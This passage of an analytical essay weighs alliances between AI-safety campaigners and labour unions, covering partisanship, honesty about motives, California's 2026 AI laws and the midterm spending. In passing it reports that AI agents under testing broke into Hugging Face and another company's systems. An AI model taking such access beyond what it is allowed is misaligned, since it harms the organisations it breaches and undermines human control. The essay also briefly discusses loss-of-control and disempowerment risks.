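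Opponents have already accused McCoy's group of this, as Leicht predicted. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls Humans First a fake grassroots movement and a vehicle for effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that funded much of the early research on AI safety. The Dossier is a hostile, partisan newsletter, and its claims are unverified.

That criticism would be much harder to make against an established union, which had members and elected officers long before it had any view on AI. Leicht's own proposal is close to such an alliance. He recommends narrow groups that speak for particular people on particular issues, such as labour and work. He and McCoy both want workers to press for rules on AI, but they disagree about whether workers should do so as part of a movement for AI safety.

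People may blame experts for what other campaigners do. Leicht mentions research on environmental protest suggesting that vocal activists can help moderates, as long as people see the two as clearly separate. He doubts this would happen in AI safety, where the same donors may fund both.

So far, people worried about extinction have caused the embarrassments, not workers. In April 2026, an attacker threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk and had reportedly posted in PauseAI's online chat. PauseAI condemned the attack. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman soon after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he called burning down AI laboratories a proper reaction to the race. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down.

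The Transformer essay draws the opposite lesson from the attack, arguing that angry people need organised, peaceful ways to act. It points out that decades of climate activism did not lead to comparable violence against oil executives. This is only an analogy, but a union experienced in running lawful protests could plausibly make a movement more disciplined.

No known survey has measured whether people trust AI experts less when those experts work with unions. An experiment could test this fairly easily by showing people the same expert warning with and without a union's signature.

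### Left against right

Unions in many countries have close ties to parties of the left, so an alliance with them could make safety look like a left-wing cause. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht predicted in 2025 that Democrats would be more likely than Republicans to campaign against AI over jobs. A party that governs during an AI boom can't easily run against it. AI also threatens young, urban office workers most, and many of them vote Democratic. Republicans could describe AI as moving work from city offices to data-centre construction sites. Leicht thinks it would be a mistake to count on job losses to produce political support for strict regulation, because parties can promise to deal with the losses in other ways.

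Polls of voters are more encouraging, since majorities in both parties see a high risk to jobs and want stricter regulation. But Leicht's prediction is mainly about party leaders, who also have donors to consider and a record in government to defend, so they may disagree even when their voters agree.

The parties are further apart on inequality than on job loss, so a campaign about jobs may divide people less than one about billionaires, even though both would appeal to unions. A reader commenting on the Transformer essay argues that the populist right would respond to warnings about both mass unemployment and extinction if campaigners put them in its own terms. They could say, for instance, that mass unemployment would leave people on permanent state payments with no way to improve their position through hard work. The reader also points out that a purely left-wing movement is unlikely to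 influence a right-wing administration.

Staying away from unions wouldn't guarantee political neutrality either. Liberals have become more afraid than conservatives that AI will end humanity, even without a major alliance between campaigners and labour.

### Honesty about motives

Sherman describes the worries of ordinary people as "side roads" to his own destination. Whether this is honest depends on what he tells his allies. A campaigner can say openly that she worries most about extinction and also wants better unemployment insurance. If she hides her main worry, her allies may feel used when they find out.

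People in AI safety have particular reason to be careful about this, because others already doubt their motives. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, has accused traditional safety groups of being too close to AI development. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher quoted in the Transformer essay, says it is as if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

Masley's rule is that campaigners should never attract supporters with claims they know to be false. His main examples are exaggerated figures about the water and energy that data centres use. He calls worries about AI's long-term effect on jobs real and important, so his rule allows an alliance over jobs, but not one that blames AI for every layoff. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* argues that companies which hired too many people during the pandemic have blamed AI for cuts it didn't cause.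 The article's publisher, DeepLearning.AI, sells AI courses and has an interest in calming such fears, but campaigners should still check whether AI caused a layoff before they join a protest over it.

Allies don't need to share each other's priorities. A reader replying to Hashim's article recommends that safety advocates build trust with the populist left by making trades. For example, a union could openly support compulsory testing in return for safety advocates' help with a retraining bill, and neither side would have to pretend it had changed its mind.

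*The current AI strategic landscape*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also calls for a movement that engages everyone, but says people must work honestly for what they believe in. Polls can't show how much a campaign would suffer from concealing its motives, because respondents rarely learn who is behind a message. Researchers could test this by showing people a warning about jobs, telling some of them that its sponsor mainly fears extinction, and seeing whether they still want to sign up.

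### If the jobs don't disappear in time

An alliance that depends on mass unemployment could come too late. Hashim's newsletter also reported a Forecasting Research Institute survey of more than 150 economists, AI experts and skilled forecasters. Most expected AI to be far more capable by 2030, but the economists did not expect unprecedented economic fallout in the near future. If both forecasts are right, dangerous systems could arrive before the labour revolt that campaigners hope will stop them.

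Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will stop paying for ever more powerful models unless earlier ones make money. Companies therefore have to sell AI to employers first, so they expect job losses to come before the danger. But companies can make a lot of money from AI that helps staff rather than replacing them. Agents that OpenAI was still testing also broke into Hugging Face, which shows that a system can do damage before it affects employment. A break-in is far less serious than a threat to humanity's survival, so the incident weakens their reply but doesn't refute it.

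The same incident is evidence for their view that accidents alone won't produce a ban, since support for a pause seemed no higher afterwards than in 2023.

In ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, a 2026 interview, Leicht discusses why even a small amount of AI-driven unemployment could upend national politics, especially if AI agents start to replace junior office workers. He thinks anxiety about job losses usually drives politics more than the losses themselves, so anxiety alone could be enough. Surveys give some reason to doubt this, because most Americans already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and nothing like the uprising that Sterri and Skjelbred describe has followed.

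If mass job losses never come, campaigners who predicted them will look foolish, and people may dismiss their other warnings too. Campaigners could avoid most of this risk by asking for insurance against job losses instead of predicting them. For example, they could call for a fund that pays for retraining only if jobs disappear, which is a sensible policy even for someone who thinks they probably won't.

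### One problem or two?

Some people think the question of an alliance is badly put because they see a single problem. McCoy calls jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centres the "symptoms". The underlying problem, in his view, is a group of unaccountable investors and executives who want to concentrate power in their companies. *We are fighting a shared battle* similarly traces most harms from advanced AI to the same actors. Sen. Bernie Sanders linked the two concerns when he presented the data-centre bill. According to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the bill would pause AI development to ensure humanity's safety, and Sanders objected to letting a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" reshape the economy and democracy.

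Another version of the argument concerns what specialists call gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies have to take some account of ordinary people because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI did all the work, people would lose much of that leverage, and a society run largely by machines might slowly stop serving them. The Transformer essay presents gradual disempowerment, along with loss of control, as a natural extension of job displacement and concentrated power. If that's right, people who fear for their jobs have already noticed an early stage of the larger danger.

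The link is convincing for gradual disempowerment, but much less so for a sudden loss of control. Reckless companies may make both job loss and loss of control worse, but replacing them would solve only the first problem. If an elected and fully accountable public body took over every AI company, it could share the profits, protect workers and refuse to automate jobs that people valued. It still wouldn't know how to control a system much more intelligent than its own engineers.

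The one-cause view also encourages campaigners to put the most affected people at the centre because they will fight hardest, a rule McCoy recommends from left-wing organising. This works for job losses, which fall on some people before others, but extinction would affect everybody equally, so there is no most affected group to lead the campaign against it.

Treating the two problems as one can also confuse people about what a movement wants. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, an essay that circulated on the forum LessWrong, says that people who fear an AI takeover no longer agree on a name for themselves. It argues that factions with smaller concerns took over the term "AI safety".

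Some people in AI safety have a more practical objection to such an alliance. They say listeners tend to imagine superintelligence as a better chatbot instead of a system that could outwit whole governments, and that talking about present-day jobs makes this misconception harder to correct. They also argue that politicians will adopt the drastic policies they think necessary, such as an international halt to frontier development, only if those politicians understand the danger.

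Some potential allies don't believe AI could cause a catastrophe. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* notes that some of the industry's opponents fear extinction, while others dismiss such warnings as industry hype. Local campaigners may also lose interest in the larger questions once they have stopped the data centre in their neighbourhood. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, data-centre protesters and researchers who write about superintelligence.

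A more modest version of the one-cause argument avoids most of these difficulties. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes that people whose reasons don't fully overlap can still unite against concentrated power and wealth, and urges campaigners to look for this common ground in unions, churches and town halls. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that lawmakers from both American parties have warned about the power a few AI companies now hold. But campaigners would have to choose their words carefully, because messages about inequality did poorly in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues.

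Polls could show whether voters see a connection between the two problems. A pollster could ask people who fear both job losses and losing control of AI whether stricter oversight of AI companies would make them less worried about each. The answers wouldn't settle whether the problems have one cause, since that depends on how companies and AI systems behave.

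## What have alliances between the two groups achieved so far?

No alliance between people worried about catastrophe and people worried about work seems to have won a law yet. Both groups have won laws in California, but with different supporters. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing and, three weeks later, a ban on dismissals decided by AI alone. Candidates who attacked the AI industry did well in the midterm elections of 3 November, though many campaigned on data centres, which voters mostly oppose for reasons other than catastrophe or job loss.

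### An actors' union and a safety bill

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that could kill many people. Leicht writes in his essay on labour politics that safety advocates sought the support of SAG-AFTRA, the union of American actors and broadcasters. The union urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, but he vetoed it.

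The actors' union and the bill were an odd match, because actors mostly fear that studios and advertisers will copy their faces and voices without paying them, and the bill did nothing about that. An actors' union could also do little about Newsom's stated objection, which was that the bill would impose strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether it was used in high-risk settings (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

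SAG-AFTRA has since worked with whoever offered protection for performers. In March 2026 it welcomed the Trump administration's plan for national AI legislation, which favours a single nationwide policy over state laws like SB 1047. Fox News' *Hollywood union praises Trump's AI policy as 'protections for human creativity'* quotes the union's support for a federal law against unauthorised digital copies of people. In September, Newsom signed SB 1050, which the union had sponsored, at its headquarters. Random Lengths News' *New California Law Protects Workers, Requires Disclosures on AI Generated Advertising* (2026) reports that the law makes advertisers disclose when a performer is AI-generated. The union's record suggests that endorsing one safety bill doesn't make a group a lasting ally.

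Part of what SB 1047's supporters wanted became law anyway in 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53. It requires certain developers of advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. The unions did worse that year. According to CalMatters' *Union leaders have a message for Newsom* (2026), several AI bills they backed failed in the legislature or were vetoed by Newsom, including one to protect truck drivers from driverless vehicles. This suggests that safety advocates can make some progress without labour's help. But SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, which companies probably found much easier to accept than SB 1047.

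### Sanders, Bannon and the search for a broad base

In February 2026 Bernie Sanders visited the Berkeley offices of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to meet Nate Soares, its president, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about extinction from AI. Transformer argues that Sanders was the first prominent politician to do this because he has built his career on opposing unaccountable billionaires, and stopping superintelligence would mean opposing some of the same people.

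The meeting may have changed Sanders's arguments more than his demands. He had already called for a moratorium on data centres in December 2025. By the time he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to impose one in spring 2026, the risk of human extinction was a large part of his case. Their bill is the most prominent proposal based on both job-loss fear and catastrophic-risk concern, but Congress has not passed it.

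On the right, Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed a Future of Life Institute statement in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The concerns it listed included people becoming economically obsolete and human extinction. People on both the left and the right signed it, so it is probably the broadest joint demand so far, but no government has adopted the ban.

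Two campaign groups have tried different ways of recruiting people with varied worries about AI. Alex McCoy of Humans First expects protests about everyday worries, such as jobs, to matter most. He thinks Congress will legislate on AI whatever safety advocates do, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the law. Felix de Simone, organising director of PauseAI US, told Transformer that his group accepts people with any worry about AI if they agree with its proposed solutions.

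Because of PauseAI's rule, new members are unlikely to replace its central demand with their own, but its protests have stayed small. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, has said that people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting." She spoke at the March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office, where turnout was low. AI-generated coverage of that protest showed a dense crowd around a banner about saving jobs, but the real protesters carried signs such as "IT'S SMART ENOUGH", which would mean little to someone worried about their pay.

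Humans First's approach could attract more people, but the group doesn't yet seem to have a law to show for it.

### Campaigns against data centres

Local campaigns against data centres have had more tangible results. By election day, 43 cities had voted to restrict data centre construction, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

The motives for opposing data centres still seem to be mainly local. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) cites the environment and resources, and HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) cites electricity bills. But opinions of AI also matter, as voters who thought AI would do more harm than good tended to oppose a data centre in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one.

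A city council that blocks a data centre because of its water use has no reason to demand safety tests for the models that would have run there. Unions may hesitate to join a campaign against a data centre, because building one creates work for electricians and construction workers.

### California's laws of September 2026

California is the best comparison because its legislature and governor dealt with both kinds of demand within a month. The table shows the laws closest to each concern.

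| Law | Signed | What it does | Known backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | 9 September | Set standards for independent AI auditors and create a public register of them | OpenAI |
| SB 947 | 30 September | Stops employers relying only on AI to dismiss or discipline someone | California Federation of Labor Unions (sponsor) |
| SB 951 | 30 September | Makes employers disclose when AI causes a mass layoff | California Federation of Labor Unions (sponsor) |
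| AB 1864 | 30 September | Makes companies that sell synthetic genes check their customers and orders | – |

The legislators who wrote the auditing laws argued for them on grounds of safety, not employment. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that the industry can't be left to "grade its own homework". The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it thought they would create separate Californian standards while national and international ones were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills and also asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do.

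The laws are weaker than they sound. No developer has to commission an audit to do business in California, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Instead, one of the laws encourages audits by providing that they can reduce a company's legal liability if its AI causes harm. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raised the possibility of placing independent inspectors inside the leading AI companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch", either of which would go well beyond voluntary audits.

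The unions used a different kind of pressure. In February 2026 Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, warned that union members would have little motivation to campaign for a presidential candidate who ignored what was taking their jobs. Newsom, who was widely expected to run, had reasons to resist because the state faced a projected $18 billion deficit and depended increasingly on AI for tax revenue. But Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that he eventually signed seven of the nine AI bills the unions wanted. He vetoed two that would have protected health-care workers.

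Labour won these laws before AI had caused obvious mass unemployment. Michael Bernick, a former head of California's employment department, says in CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections* that the latest data showed no significant overall effect on jobs in the state. Organised workers who posed a credible political threat were apparently enough to win them. Their demands were also fairly modest, since a company can still replace its staff if a human approves the dismissals and it discloses AI-related layoffs.

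State senator Jerry McNerney took up both concerns, writing SB 813 on auditing and SB 947 on dismissals. Both were meant to let people outside the AI system check it. Keeping the bills separate may have helped both pass. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to SB 947, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, while the software industry fought the auditing laws. A combined bill would have given both groups of opponents a reason to fight all of it, and OpenAI might not have supported a package that also restricted employers.

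The unions also see technology companies differently. In the Los Angeles Times' *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers* (2026), Gonzalez complains that Newsom's meetings on AI had included only lobbyists for AI and technology companies, and she rejects working with "bosses who want no guardrails". Her position would make an alliance awkward for safety advocates who have an AI company's support.

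AB 1864, the law on synthetic genes, addresses the catastrophic risk that someone could order genetic material to recreate a dangerous virus. Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced it together with the workplace laws. The governor was announcing everything he had signed that day, including rules on deepfakes, so the joint announcement does not show a bargain between the two groups. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) claimed victory for its own workplace bills.

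### The midterm elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) says opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Two rival networks of political committees spent heavily on AI policy. Both used super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates. The two networks can be compared using figures NDTV Profit published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

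| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen and other technology investors | Anthropic, its co-founder Dario Amodei, and AI safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

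Leading the Future's success rate of 85% is higher than Public First's 59%, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted 12 competitive races decided by the morning after the election, and the side that crypto and AI committees supported had lost nine of them. Her count includes the cryptocurrency industry's money, so it doesn't measure the effect of AI spending alone.

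The most surprising loss was in South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Two committees linked to the AI industry spent $4.8 million there backing the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham (UA.News, *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) notes that most Republicans with such backing lost. But 2026 was a bad year for Republicans, so many of these candidates might have lost even without the industry's money.

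The safety side has also lost a race in which it spent more. Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost his Democratic primary in June, although Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. His defeat still hurt the other side, because it mobilised safety advocates and led OpenAI employees to protest against the political donations of their president, Greg Brockman. He then cancelled a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future.

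Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote a major AI law in Colorado, both won seats in the House of Representatives with Public First's help. These were victories for people who want AI regulated, but not obviously for an alliance with labour. In North Carolina, Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee defeat a progressive challenger, Nida Allam, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Races like this may make it harder for safety campaigners who want to ally with the populist left to win its trust.

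Candidates who ran against the industry talked a great deal about data centres. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas made them central to their winning campaigns. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, combined several fears when he said the new majority should protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". In his victory speech in Georgia, Jon Ossoff said that technology tycoons build bunkers while warning that their own AI could end humanity. He used the danger to attack the tycoons rather than to promise a particular safety law.

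Some candidates supported by Leading the Future now want regulation too. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and backed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids." The AI industry may get a hearing from candidates it helps to elect, but it can't rely on their votes.

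The exit polls don't distinguish between the fears that moved voters. NBC's poll found that two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good. CBS News found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not their most important issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes a similar result as a majority calling data centres a top issue, which sounds as if voters had ranked them above other issues.

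Views on data centres also didn't reliably change how people voted. Most opponents of a local data centre voted for Democrats, but most Republicans opposed one too and still voted overwhelmingly for their party. The strongest claim of an electoral effect comes from Climate Power, an advocacy group. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026), the group's poll found that voters in battleground races trusted Democrats over Republicans on AI data centres by 21 points. That lead doesn't show how many votes the issue won for Democrats, and the group has an interest in persuading them to keep campaigning on it.

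### Did catastrophic risk get crowded out?

Leicht predicted that campaigners worried about catastrophe would lose out when their allies had to compromise. These cases don't really test that prediction, because no joint bill got far enough for anyone to bargain over its clauses. SB 1047 reached the governor's desk as a safety bill, with the actors' union as a late supporter. Sanders's bill gave extinction as a reason but never came close to passing.

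In California, demands about catastrophic risk advanced separately and in a weaker form. SB 53 requires disclosure instead of the precautions that SB 1047 would have required, and the auditing laws regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire them. A union willing to threaten a governor's career might have won something stronger, but none seems to have tried. In the cities' data-centre campaigns, these demands were largely absent from the start. The midterm candidates mostly mentioned extinction briefly, in speeches about billionaires.

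Safety advocates' most helpful ally in 2026 may have been part of the AI industry. OpenAI supported the auditing laws, and people connected with Anthropic funded the main group that backed pro-regulation candidates. This support probably depends on the rules being ones these companies can accept, so it could disappear if campaigners asked for a real slowdown or a ban.

These cases are weak evidence about alliances in general. SB 1047, Sanders's bill and the call for a ban on superintelligence could be counted as three failed joint efforts, but even if such efforts succeeded half the time, all three would fail one time in eight. Most ambitious bills fail, whoever supports them. The Californian cases also depend heavily on Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and most needed the unions' goodwill in 2026, when he was preparing to run for president. By then, AI agents had broken into a company's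 systems and the public had turned further against AI, so labour's pressure was not the only change.

Congress could provide a better test in 2027. Before the election, Leicht told ChinaTalk that he expected candidates to stay fairly quiet about AI, though many did not. He also expected both parties to feel obliged to legislate once they had seen how much voters cared. A federal law would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, so Democrats would have to win over some Republicans. If safety advocates and unions supported the same bill, the changes made to win those votes would show which demands each group was prepared to give up.
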